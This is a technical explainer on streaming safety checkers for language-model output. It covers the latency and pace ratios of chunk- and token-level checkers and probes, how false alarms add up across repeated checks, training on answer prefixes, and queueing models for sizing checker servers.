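A single check at the end of a 4,000-token answer would read 4,000 tokens, while 400 evenly spaced checks that each reread the answer so far would read about 800,000. If reading took 0.02 milliseconds per token (an invented figure), the checker would spend 16 seconds reading the answer instead of 0.08. Each check would also take longer than the one before, so a checker that kept up at the start of an answer might fall behind towards the end. Rereading a 2,000-token policy at every check would add another 800,000 tokens.

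A checker can avoid nearly all of this by keeping its KV cache between checks, so that it reads each of the answer's 4,000 tokens only once. The cache works only if the earlier part of the input stays the same, so new text has to go at or near the end. SentGuard's prompt follows this order, with the instructions first, then the user's message, the answer so far and a short closing marker. The server also has to keep a separate cache for every answer in progress and send each answer's chunks to the machine that holds its cache.

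Caching reduces how much text the checker has to reread, but not how many verdicts it has to produce. At 36 milliseconds each, 400 checks take 14.4 seconds, even if the checker spends none of that time on old text.

NVIDIA's toolkit also limits re-reading, by checking chunks of about 200 tokens and carrying over only the 50 tokens before each one. If each check reads 250 tokens, a 4,000-token answer needs 20 checks, which read just under 5,000 tokens in total without a cache. But the checker cannot connect a sentence with text from 300 tokens earlier. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as spotting invented facts, and says that 128-token chunks reduce latency but may cause the checker to miss violations that run across chunks.

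Chunks could also grow as the answer goes on, because a generator that writes 40 tokens a second soon gets far ahead of a person who reads 6. After a first chunk of 10 tokens, the second could have 66 and the third 440 without the reader running out of text. A 4,000-token answer would need five checks instead of the 400 needed with 10-token chunks, and a checker without a cache would read about 8,000 tokens instead of 802,000. These figures are calculated, not measured, and people who skim would run into pauses. The generator would also write more text before a check could stop it, although the user would not see that text.

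### The pace ratio

The pace ratio, r, is the checker's time per decision divided by the generator's time to write the text that the decision covers. For SentGuard's ten-token chunks, r is 0.14 when the generator writes 40 tokens a second, 0.58 at 160 and 1.15 at 320.

The delay depends on r, the time taken to check a chunk divided by the time taken to generate it. If the generator stops for each check, the answer takes longer by a fraction r. At 40 tokens a second, SentGuard adds 576 milliseconds to a four-second answer, or 14%. If the generator keeps writing during checks, the checker adds almost nothing to the finishing time while r is below 1, but falls further behind with every chunk when r is above 1. A checker that handles one decision at a time can keep up with at most 1/r answers at once, so SentGuard could follow about seven generators writing at 40 tokens a second. In practice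 it would follow fewer, because chunks from different answers would sometimes arrive together and have to wait.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) compares the time per token of a safety checker with that of two text generators from the Llama 3 family. The checker, StreamGuard, reads an answer token by token and estimates how harmful its likely continuations are. The researchers timed several sizes of it on an H100, starting 1,024 tokens into a text and averaging over the next 1,024 tokens and 100 runs. The generator with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and the one with 70 billion, spread over two GPUs, took 99.2.

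| StreamGuard version | Time per decision | r with the 8B generator | r with the 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion parameters | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| 1 billion (Llama) | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

All the ratios are below 1, so every version kept up on average. The largest kept up with the smaller generator by only 0.3 milliseconds per token, so a small slowdown would make it fall behind. This narrow margin is expected, because the two models are about the same size and each makes one pass per token. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, even the largest StreamGuard was about ten times as fast as it needed to be.

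Kavumba and colleagues used a simple software setup and expect production servers to run both models faster. That could change the ratios, since a faster generator leaves less time for each check. They also timed each checker on its own, so the results provide little evidence about a checker that many generators share.

They mostly discuss what they call pipelined checking, in which the checker runs alongside the generator and the system doesn't hold text back. If a verdict comes late, the user has already seen some of the text. They estimate the number of further tokens that reach the user after a block by rounding r up to a whole number and subtracting one. When r is below 1, the estimate is zero, although the user has already received the token that triggered the block.

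For r above 1, this estimate is too low if the checker reads tokens one at a time, because its delay grows throughout the answer. Suppose r is 1.5 and the harmful part starts at token 300. The estimate gives one extra token, but the generator has written about 450 tokens by the time the checker judges token 300, so the user may have seen 150 tokens of harmful text. A checker that reads all the waiting tokens in one pass would stay within about three tokens of the generator. None of the pairs that Kavumba and colleagues measured had a ratio above 1, so this does not affect their results, but it matters to anyone who uses the estimate to choose a checker.

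Network time does not affect the pace ratio either. If each trip between the generator and the checker takes 10 milliseconds, every verdict arrives 20 milliseconds late, enough time for the 8-billion-parameter generator to produce about two tokens. This delay stays the same throughout the answer as long as the checker keeps up. The user sees everything slightly later if there is a hold-back buffer; otherwise, a couple more harmful tokens get through before a block.

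### Separate checkers that judge every token

Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, is a language model, separate from the generator, that checks an answer token by token. It has two small classifiers on its last layer, one for the user's message and one for the answer. As the generator writes, the system passes each new token to the checker, which updates its stored state and labels the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. Each decision takes one short pass because the checker doesn't write out a verdict.

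Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when two tokens in a row get a bad label, to avoid false alarms from a single odd token. Kavumba and colleagues use the same rule for StreamGuard. If the system releases each token as soon as its label arrives, the user sees the first bad token before the second one triggers the flag. A system can prevent this by holding back any token with a bad label until the next token's label arrives. This would not delay ordinary text, because only tokens with bad labels would wait.

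Judging one token at a time uses a GPU inefficiently unless the checker processes many answers at once. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that one step of a token checker on an otherwise idle H100 took 22.2 milliseconds for a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 answers together. The step took only 7% longer with 64 answers because most of the time for a single answer went on starting the work on the GPU. At 64 answers, the checker judged 2,705 tokens a second, or 0.37 milliseconds per token.

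Each answer still waits for the full 23.7-millisecond step. HaloGuard just keeps up with a generator that writes 40 tokens a second, or one every 25 milliseconds, with a pace ratio of 0.95. The ratio would be 2.4 for the 8-billion-parameter generator that Kavumba and colleagues timed. The developers say that software improvements they have not yet made would substantially shorten the step for a single answer, but they don't say how much the improvements would help with 64 answers.

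HaloGuard's training inputs went up to 2,048 tokens, so its developers score longer answers in two windows, one from the start and one from the end. A system cannot place the second window until the answer ends, which makes the method hard to use while the generator is still writing.

### Monitors inside the generator

A probe avoids running a second language model by reading the generator's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 16 million trainable parameters that scores every token. For each token, the probe picks four of the generator's layers to read and combines their activations with its record of the answer so far. The system withholds each new token until the probe has scored it, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

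Wei and colleagues measured the probe's delay on one A800 GPU, with Qwen3-8B as the generator and one request at a time. The probe ran but could not stop the answer, so the runs with and without it produced exactly the same text. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,024, the request took 19.32 seconds without the probe and 21.71 with it, an increase of 12.36%, or 2.33 milliseconds per token. The added time per token barely changed when they varied the prompt from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

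The probe's pace ratio is only 0.12, lower than that of any StreamGuard version with the 8-billion-parameter generator. Yet the probe slows the answer by 12%, while StreamGuard should add almost no delay because it runs alongside the generator. In these tests, the generator waited for the probe after every token, so the whole pace ratio became delay. Running the two at the same time would remove most of that delay, but Wei and colleagues did not test this. StreamGuard's lower delay also required a separate model, which ran on its own GPU in the tests.

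The first token took 103.5 milliseconds without the probe and 127.2 with it. The increase of 23.6 milliseconds is about ten times as long as an ordinary check takes. Most of it is probably the wait for one more generator pass, which takes about 19 milliseconds. The probe needs a token's activations to score it, and the generator computes those only in the pass that produces the next token. The check itself takes another 2.3 milliseconds, and the remaining 2 or 3 probably go to the probe's summary of the prompt. Every later token also reaches the user one pass late, but these delays don't add up, so the whole answer finishes only one pass later.

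*PGuard* uses the same overlap. The pass that predicts the next token also supplies the activations for judging the current one, and reading the prompt gives a verdict on the user's message before the answer starts. PGuard reduces throughput by about 2%, but this figure is not directly comparable with ADTGuard's 12% slowdown, because the two measure different things and PGuard ran inside an optimised server. PGuard can further reduce the work by scoring only some tokens, since harm usually shows up over a phrase or a passage. But if the probe scores every eighth token, the system must hold back up to eight tokens or risk showing some of them unchecked.

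One probe cannot check every model a company uses. Wei and colleagues trained a separate probe for each generator, and a company that rents a model normally cannot see its activations. Kavumba and colleagues give this as a reason to build checkers that read only text.

Even a check on every token can let harmful text through. In one of ADTGuard's tests, a user asked for gentle-sounding ways to mock someone's weight. The probe's score rose with each taunt and passed the threshold at token 105. The system withheld the rest of the answer, including six more taunts, but it had already released the first four. A hold-back buffer of one token hides only the token that triggers the alarm, not the text before it. A whole-answer check would have withheld all the taunts, provided the checker flagged the answer.

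### Showing text before the check finishes

Some systems show users an answer while it is still being checked. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two modes for Guardrails, the company's toolkit for adding checks to applications. By default, every check finishes before the user sees any output. In streaming mode, the checks on the user's message still come first, but the answer then streams to the user while the output checks run. OpenAI warns that in this mode "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". It recommends streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters, and the default where safety or legal compliance comes first.

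NVIDIA's example configuration for streaming turns on a setting called stream_first, which sends the user each token as the generator writes it. The toolkit also collects the tokens and checks them in chunks, which are 200 tokens long in the example. If a chunk fails, the toolkit sends an error message, and the application has to decide what to do about the text already on the user's screen. NVIDIA warns in its post that objectionable text may already have reached the user by then, so its claim in the same post that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content from being exposed cannot be true with stream_first on.

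At 40 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes five seconds to write, so harmful text at the start of it could stay on screen for five seconds before the check even begins. Someone reading at 6 tokens a second would read about 30 tokens in that time, and a program receiving the answer would have all 200. Holding each chunk back until it passes would prevent this, but the first text would appear after five seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for SentGuard's ten-token chunks.

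In both of these streaming modes, a slow checker leaves harmful text visible for longer but does not delay the user. A team that measures only response times will therefore not notice when its checker falls behind. With a hold-back buffer, the same slowdown makes text appear late, which users can notice and monitoring tools can detect.

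## How accurately a checker judges unfinished text

A hold-back buffer protects the user only if the checker can recognise harm in the part of the answer it has read. This is harder than judging a complete answer, because the checker has less text and makes many decisions about the same answer.

### Why early checks are harder

Harmful text often follows a harmless opening. In an example from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a user asks how to poison themselves with carbon monoxide. The first sentence of the answer lists common sources of the gas, as a safety leaflet would, and the second begins the advice on self-poisoning. A checker that has read only the first sentence must rely mostly on the question. If it blocks the answer at that point, it will also block answers that begin the same way but go on to recommend ventilation or urge the user to get help.

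The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads whole answers, had an average F1 score of 83.9 across seven English test sets. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges every token, averaged 81.1. Some of that gap may exist because only Qwen3Guard-Gen writes out its verdict.

### How false alarms add up

A checker that reads a finished answer once has one chance to block a good answer by mistake. A checker that reads it in 16 chunks has 16 chances, and a single false alarm ends the answer. If each check wrongly flags harmless text with probability p, and the checks are independent, the share of harmless answers that n checks will block is

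1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a checker has a 0.5% false positive rate per check, it would block 7.7% of harmless answers over 16 checks, assuming its errors are independent and a single flag blocks the answer. For a 4,000-token answer checked every ten tokens, which needs 400 checks, the chance of a wrongful block rises to 87%. To block only 1% of harmless answers over 16 checks, the checker would need a false positive rate of about 0.06% per check.

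Neighbouring checks on an answer usually give the same verdict, because each one covers all the earlier text plus about ten new tokens. A checker that mistakes a history of chemical weapons for instructions will probably do so at many of its checks. If all 16 verdicts always agreed, the share of harmless answers flagged would stay at 0.5%, and if they were independent, it would be 7.7%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, so a team can't work it out from the error rate of a single check. It has to run the checker over harmless answers chunk by chunk and count how many are flagged at least once.

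Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces false alarms from stray errors by flagging text only when it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe. If errors were independent and affected 0.5% of tokens, a harmless 160-token answer would have a 55% chance of at least one mistaken unsafe label, but only about a 0.4% chance of two in a row. The rule helps much less when the checker misjudges the topic, because the mistaken labels then continue for a whole passage.

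Repeated checks also give the checker more chances to catch harm. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored several checkers on their verdict at the end of the answer, and again under a rule that blocks the answer if any token is flagged. On answers to one set of prompts, the any-token rule cut the F1 score of ShieldHead, a probe, from 59 to 33. It raised Llama Guard 3's score from 48 to 56, probably because that checker had missed so much harm that the extra catches outweighed the extra false alarms.

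### Measuring detection in unfinished answers

Yu and colleagues, who built SentGuard, measure detection within k sentences, the share of harmful answers that a checker flags by the time it has read the first k sentences. Their "sentences" are the chunks that SentGuard's splitter produces, about ten tokens each. The researchers count k from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins, so a checker can score well by reacting to an alarming topic before anything harmful appears.

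Their streaming false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the checker flags at any point. It shows whether a checker detects harmful text early by flagging too much, so it needs to be read alongside the measure of early detection.

Kavumba and colleagues, who built StreamGuard, measure when a checker flags an answer relative to where the harm begins. They use 813 harmful answers from a test set by Zhao and colleagues, in which people marked the first harmful sentence of each answer. A flag is on time if it comes by the end of that sentence, even before the harm begins, and late if it comes afterwards. If the checker never flags the answer, that counts as a miss. The marked sentence is the answer's opening sentence in 91% of cases, so the test provides little evidence about harm that begins deep in a long answer.

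### SentGuard against seven other checkers

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with seven other checkers on five test sets. Two of these, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are general-purpose models that the researchers simply asked for a verdict. One of the test sets, StreamSafe, is their own, and it includes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The first two columns of figures are averages over the five sets:

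| Checker | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Harmless answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged on StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 69.6% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 77.9% | 18.5% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard | 80.1% | 22.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.7% | 22.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.1% | 11.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% | 7.4% |
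| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% | 9.8% |

Llama Guard 3, which was trained on complete texts, flagged 59.4% of the harmless StreamSafe answers at some point. When it checked the same answers whole, its F1 score was 91.8, which means it wrongly flagged at most about 14% of the harmless ones. Most of its false alarms therefore came from judging unfinished text. A likely cause is the reasoning in StreamSafe, where a model may discuss a dangerous request at length before refusing it. A checker that has read only the discussion cannot tell that a refusal is coming.

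StreamSafe favours SentGuard, which was trained on other conversations from the same collection. With StreamSafe excluded from the test data, SentGuard caught 90.7% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 8.1% of harmless ones, compared with 77.8% and 8.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard still leads in early detection on other people's data, but its advantage in false alarms almost disappears.

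Some of SentGuard's speed may come from reacting to the question. Its instructions are to judge only the answer, but its input includes the question, which probably affects the verdict. On the Safe-RLHF dataset, it caught 96% of harmful answers after a single ten-token chunk, which is often too short to contain much harm. It also flagged 15% of the harmless answers in that dataset.

A false positive rate of 7.4% would be a serious problem in everyday use. If one answer in a hundred were harmful, SentGuard would block seven or eight harmless answers for every harmful one it caught. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower, because these test sets include many harmless answers to alarming questions, but measuring the difference requires testing SentGuard on the system's own traffic.

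### StreamGuard against Qwen3Guard-Stream

Kavumba and colleagues ran StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 harmful answers. They also measured false alarms on a separate set of harmless answers that share words with dangerous ones:

| Checker | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
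| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 harmful answers, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64, and the smaller Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 51. StreamGuard's advantage over the best competing model, the smaller Qwen3Guard-Stream, is therefore about 11 answers in 813.

The researchers tested their own system, StreamGuard, on data from the rival checker's developers, which makes the result more convincing than a win on their own data. But their scoring rule suits StreamGuard because it gives full credit for flags that come before the harm, and StreamGuard's training encourages early flags.

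### Training on unfinished answers

Most checkers are trained on complete answers, each with a single label. A checker can also be trained on labelled prefixes of those answers, where a prefix is the text from the start of an answer up to some point. To train SentGuard, Yu and colleagues found the first sentence with evidence of harm in each harmful answer. They labelled prefixes that stop before that sentence as safe and prefixes that include it as unsafe. The training data therefore includes versions of the same answer from before and after the point where the checker should change its verdict.

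Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, tested how much prefixes help. They trained two eight-billion-parameter checkers from the same starting weights, one on whole answers and the other on prefixes that grow by 100 characters at a time. They then tested both on Korean data from their own company, the telecoms firm KT:

| Training data | F1 on whole answers | F1 on growing answers |
|---|---|---|
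| Whole answers | 98.84 | 83.61 |
| Prefixes | 98.38 | 98.36 |

For the checker trained on whole answers, the average of the false positive and false negative rates rose from 1.16% to 19.57% when it checked answers repeatedly as they were written. The last check reads the complete answer, so repeated checks catch everything a single check would, and the whole increase must come from false alarms. By this reasoning, the checker flagged 37% to 39% of harmless answers at some point, but at most 2.3% when it read them whole. On a public Korean test set, the same calculation shows that it flagged 76% to 80% of harmless answers at some point. The checker trained on prefixes flagged at most 3.3% of harmless answers on the company's data and 4.4% on the public set.

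Prefix training made the checker flag harmful answers later, after 49% of the text on average, compared with 41% for the checker trained on whole answers. Some of those earlier flags probably came before any harm had appeared.

Yu and colleagues also report that adding prefixes to SentGuard's training raised detection within two sentences on one test set, WildGuardTest, from 61% to 89%. Some or all of this gain could come from flagging more text overall, because their comparison of the two versions doesn't include false alarms. They argue that a lower flagging threshold doesn't fully explain the gain, since detection also improved at later sentences, but a lower threshold would improve detection there too. The Korean tests are stronger evidence because they count both missed detections and false alarms.

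Labelling prefixes takes work because it requires finding where the harm begins. Li and colleagues avoid this in Kelp, a probe trained only on whole-answer labels. They assume that a harmful answer starts harmless and then turns harmful. The training teaches the probe to score the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and the last ten according to the answer's label, and it penalises scores that jump around or fall after rising. On the prompts where ShieldHead scored 33 under the any-token rule, this training raised Kelp's score from 51 to 83 and barely changed its score at the end of the answer.

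Li and colleagues also found that 16.5% of answers were harmful without a checker, 3.1% when the decision to block relied on Kelp's output at the last token, and 2.0% when any flagged token could block the answer.

### Forecasting where an answer is going

StreamGuard is trained to estimate how harmful the finished answer is likely to be, rather than whether the text so far is harmful. For each prefix, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models write four continuations each. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads whole answers then scored the 16 completed answers between 0 and 1, and the average became the training target. The prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high target although it contains no instructions. An opening such as "The" gets a low one, even if the original answer turned out to be harmful.

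The checker's caution depends on how the researchers combine the 16 scores. When they used the highest score instead of the average, StreamGuard stopped 95.1% of harmful answers on time and missed 3.8%, but its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. With the lowest score, the false positive rate fell to 4.1%, but StreamGuard stopped only 82.5% of harmful answers on time and missed 8.6%.

StreamGuard's forecasts are based on continuations from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, so it can block an answer because of what those models might have written next. If a company's own generator usually follows a risky opening with a warning or a refusal, StreamGuard could stop answers that would have been harmless. The forecasts will be too low if the generator is more likely to write harmful text than the Llama and Qwen models.

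Zhao and colleagues also used continuations to find where harm begins in the training data for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but with a safeguard against this problem. They marked a token as the start of harm only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be harmful on its own. This makes the checker less likely to learn to flag harmless openings, but it also teaches the checker to wait until harm is visible. StreamGuard's false positive rate was no higher than that of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, so the objection has little support so far, although a test on a particular company's generator could give a different result.

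### Showing text first or holding it back

A checker can count as on time even if it flags a harmful sentence only at the sentence's end. If the system shows tokens as they arrive, the user may have read the whole sentence by then, and the flag stops only what comes next. Holding each sentence back until it passes the check prevents the user from seeing any of the harmful sentence. SentGuard holds back pieces that can be shorter than a sentence, so the user may see the start of a harmful sentence before the rest triggers a block.

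An application can delete text from the screen after a late flag, but by then the user may have read or copied it, and a program that received it may have acted on it. False alarms also become more visible, because a harmless answer can disappear while someone is reading it.

Showing text before checking it has an accuracy advantage because the checker can wait for more context, or even the complete answer, and so makes fewer decisions on ambiguous openings. This may be reasonable when the worst likely outcome is a rude remark, but it is a poor choice for dangerous instructions, where a few sentences can be enough to cause harm.

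Checking text in small chunks, such as SentGuard's ten-token chunks, saves little time when the checker is fast. Holding back more text would give the checker more context. At 40 tokens a second, a 40-token buffer delays the first text by about one second, and a reader would hardly notice the buffer after that.

Zhao and colleagues used a 40-token buffer when they combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a method that discards flagged text and has the generator try again, up to five times. On mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7% when a Qwen model judged them, and from 64.7% to 95.7% when WildGuard did. Users waited for 70 extra tokens on average, or about 1.8 seconds at 40 tokens a second. When the generator reasoned before answering, the wait was 101 tokens. With this method, a false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of cutting it off, although every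 retry adds work for the generator and the checker.

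## Waiting times and capacity when demand is high

The delays so far assume that the checker is free whenever a piece of text arrives. A checker that serves many users is often busy, and then a new check has to wait its turn. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts the wait mostly from utilization (ρ), the share of the time that the checker is busy:

ρ = arrival rate × time per check ÷ number of servers

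Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check and runs 16 checks on an average answer. Suppose one server runs these checks one at a time. Each answer keeps it busy for 576 milliseconds, so it can handle at most 1.74 answers a second. At 1.2 answers a second, it receives 19.2 checks a second and ρ is 0.69. At 1.6 answers a second, ρ is 0.92.

### How the wait depends on utilization

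A new check waits for the check in progress to finish and for every check already in line. Call the average wait W, the average time per check S, and the average time left on a check in progress R. The server is busy with probability ρ, so the check in progress costs the newcomer ρ × R on average. By Little's law, the average number of checks in line equals the arrival rate times W. Each of them takes S, so together they cost ρ × W. Adding the two gives W = ρR + ρW, or

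W = R × ρ/(1 − ρ)

This assumes that the server handles checks in the order they arrive and that arrivals follow a Poisson process. This means the chance of a new arrival in the next instant is always the same, regardless of earlier arrivals.

R depends on how much the check times vary. The simplest textbook model assumes an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are very long. R then equals S, and the wait is S × ρ/(1 − ρ). If every check takes exactly the same time, a newcomer arrives on average halfway through one, as *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) explains, so R is half of S and the wait halves too. For the SentGuard example the two formulas give these average waits:

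| Answers per second | Utilization | Wait, variable check times | Wait, constant check times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 19 ms | 10 ms |
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 49 ms | 24 ms |
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 81 ms | 40 ms |
| 1.6 | 0.92 | 423 ms | 212 ms |
| 1.7 | 0.98 | 1,695 ms | 847 ms |

A checker that writes a short verdict of fixed length is probably closer to the constant column, provided the texts are similar in length.

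When traffic grows by a third, from 1.2 to 1.6 answers a second, the wait grows more than fivefold. The server can clear a backlog only in the time that new checks leave free. Ten waiting checks take 360 milliseconds of work. At 1.2 answers a second, the server has 31% of its time free and clears them in about 1.2 seconds. At 1.6, it has 8% free and needs 4.6 seconds, by which time another cluster of checks has often arrived. The server also can't use idle time from a quiet minute to shorten the queue in the busy minute that follows.

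The slowest checks wait much longer than the average. In the model with variable check times, one check in a hundred waits longer than

S/(1 − ρ) × ln(100ρ)

which is 0.49 seconds at 1.2 answers a second and 2.1 seconds at 1.6.

Averaging utilization over a whole day can also make the predicted wait too short. Suppose traffic runs at 0.6 answers a second for twelve hours and 1.6 for the other twelve. The average is 1.1 answers a second, ρ averages 0.63, and the formula for variable check times predicts a wait of 62 milliseconds. But most checks arrive in the busy half of the day, so the average wait over all checks is about 313 milliseconds. A builder should therefore use the load at the busiest time of day.

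### When text piles up in the hold-back buffer

A generator that writes 160 tokens a second finishes a ten-token chunk every 62.5 milliseconds, and chunks pile up in the buffer once the wait and the check together take longer than that. At 1.2 answers a second, the wait and the check together average 76 milliseconds if check times are constant and 117 if they vary. This average passes 62.5 milliseconds at about 1.03 answers a second with constant check times, when the server is only 60% busy, and at about 0.74 with variable ones, when it is only 42% busy.

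At 40 tokens a second, a chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write, which leaves much more time for waiting and checking. If check times are constant, waiting and checking take 248 milliseconds in total at 1.6 answers a second, so the buffer just keeps up on average. If check times vary, the total is 459 milliseconds, and the buffer falls behind above about 1.49 answers a second.

Text can keep flowing at its normal speed even when the buffer holds several chunks. If every chunk appears 459 milliseconds after the generator writes it, the user waits longer only for the first words, which appear after about 0.52 seconds instead of 0.10 with the faster generator. The text pauses only when the delay grows sharply from one chunk to the next, and a person who needs 1.7 seconds to read ten tokens won't notice most of those pauses. A program that consumes the text as it arrives has to wait through them.

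### Long and short texts in one queue

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait for any mixture of check times. In the form that *Clairvoyant* (2026) uses for a language model serving one request at a time, it is

W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2

where C is the standard deviation of the check times divided by their average. C is 0 when all checks take the same time and 1 for the exponential distribution, which gives back the two columns of the table above.

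For a mixture of types, *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) averages the times and, separately, their squares, weighting each type by how common it is. Suppose nine checks in ten take 20 milliseconds and the tenth, on a long text, takes 180. The average is still 36 milliseconds, so utilization does not change, but C² is now 1.78. The average wait rises from 40 milliseconds to 112 at 1.2 answers a second, and from 212 to 588 at 1.6.

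A short check that needs 20 milliseconds of work waits 112 milliseconds to start. Long texts make up a tenth of the checks but take half of the server's busy time, so a check that arrives while the server is busy is as likely to find a long check in progress as a short one. The check in progress has 50 milliseconds left on average, which is longer than the average check takes from start to finish.

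Making the average check faster can lengthen the wait if it also makes check times more variable. *Queue & AI* (2026), which applies the same formula to human teams that work with AI, points out that high variance lengthens waits most when a system is already close to full capacity.

Limiting the length of texts shortens the wait for everyone in the queue. At Uber, 85.7% of the checker's prompts are under 1,000 tokens, according to Pal and colleagues. The checker's 4,096-token limit keeps out a few prompts that would have lengthened everyone's wait out of proportion to their number, because the formula for waiting time depends on the square of the check time.

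Another remedy is to take the shortest job first. *Clairvoyant* has to predict which jobs will be short, because nobody knows in advance how much a generator will write. This is easier for a checker with a fixed verdict, since its time depends mostly on the length of the text, which the server can measure on arrival. In the example at 1.2 answers a second, taking short checks first would cut their average wait from 112 milliseconds to 53. The average over all checks would fall to 65 milliseconds, but long checks would wait 171. At 1.6 answers a second, long checks would wait about 1.1 seconds. If the checker rereads an answer from the start for each chunk, its later checks are also its longest, so this rule would slow the ends of long answers in particular.

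### Bursts, and the train of checks from one answer

Real traffic is often less even than a Poisson process. John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 that allows for this:

W ≈ S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (Cₐ² + C²)/2

Here Cₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap. For Poisson arrivals it is 1, and the approximation matches the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula exactly. If the gaps vary twice as much, Cₐ² is 4. With constant check times, the average wait rises from 40 to 161 milliseconds at 1.2 answers a second, and from 212 to 846 milliseconds at 1.6 answers a second.

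Chunk checks also break the assumption that checks arrive independently. At 160 tokens a second, an answer sends a chunk to be checked every 62.5 milliseconds until the generator stops writing. If only one answer is being checked, its chunks never wait. Two answers that start together need 72 milliseconds of checking every 62.5 milliseconds, so the server falls 9.5 milliseconds further behind with each pair of chunks. By the sixteenth pair, one chunk waits 143 milliseconds and the other 179. With three answers, the last chunk waits about 0.75 seconds.

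Overlaps like these are common. If answers start at random times, averaging 1.2 per second, and each takes one second to write, then two or more are in progress 34% of the time and three or more 12% of the time. The server alternates between being nearly idle and falling behind, even when its average utilization looks comfortable.

Overload is milder with slower generators. At 40 tokens a second, each answer needs about 14% of the server's capacity, so it takes seven at once to overload the server. That happens about a fifth of the time at 1.2 answers a second, and seven answers exceed capacity by only 1%.

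At the other extreme, if the generator delivered all 16 chunks at once, each answer would become a single 576-millisecond job. The first chunk would then wait an average of 645 milliseconds, sixteen times the average wait with constant check times and Poisson arrivals. In that case, it would be better to check the whole answer in one call.

Kingman's approximation treats the gaps between arrivals as independent, so it doesn't account for trains of closely spaced checks if Cₐ², its term for arrival variability, is calculated from individual gaps. It is better to count the checks that arrive in each ten-second window and divide the variance of the counts by their average. This ratio is 1 for Poisson arrivals and can approach 16 for trains of 16. Using it in place of Cₐ² gives a cautious estimate. Replaying arrival times from the system's own logs through a simulated queue is better still.

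### How many servers a target wait requires

Agner Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, worked out the wait for several servers that share one queue. Let c be the number of servers and a the amount of work arriving, measured as the number of servers it would keep fully busy. The probability that a new check has to wait is

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

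and the average wait is

W = C × S/(c − a)

The Erlang C model assumes Poisson arrivals and exponential check times. With one server, it gives a mean wait of S × ρ/(1 − ρ), where S is the mean check time and ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy.

Suppose traffic grows tenfold, to 12 answers a second. The checks now contain 6.9 servers' worth of work, so seven servers are the minimum.

| Servers | Utilization | Checks that wait | Average wait |
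|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.99 | 96% | 394 ms |
| 8 | 0.86 | 61% | 20 ms |
| 9 | 0.77 | 37% | 6 ms |
| 10 | 0.69 | 21% | 2 ms |

To keep the wait and the check together under 62.5 milliseconds, the average wait must stay below 26.5 milliseconds. Eight servers are enough by this formula, but losing one raises the average wait from 20 milliseconds to 394.

Because checks arrive in trains, the system needs more servers than Erlang's formula gives. With 12 answers a second and one second to write each, the number in progress varies around an average of 12. Eight servers can keep up with 13 answers at 160 tokens a second, so they are overloaded about 32% of the time, when 14 or more are in progress. Ten servers can keep up with 17 answers and are overloaded about 6% of the time, while twelve are overloaded about 1% of the time. For trains of checks, the number of answers in progress is a better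 guide to capacity than the rate of individual checks.

Checks wait much less when servers share one queue. If ten servers each had a separate queue and each received 1.2 answers a second, checks would wait 81 milliseconds on average. With a shared queue, the average wait would fall to about 2 milliseconds, and even eight servers sharing a queue would have a shorter average wait than ten with separate queues. This is because a check in a separate queue can wait for a busy server while another server is idle.

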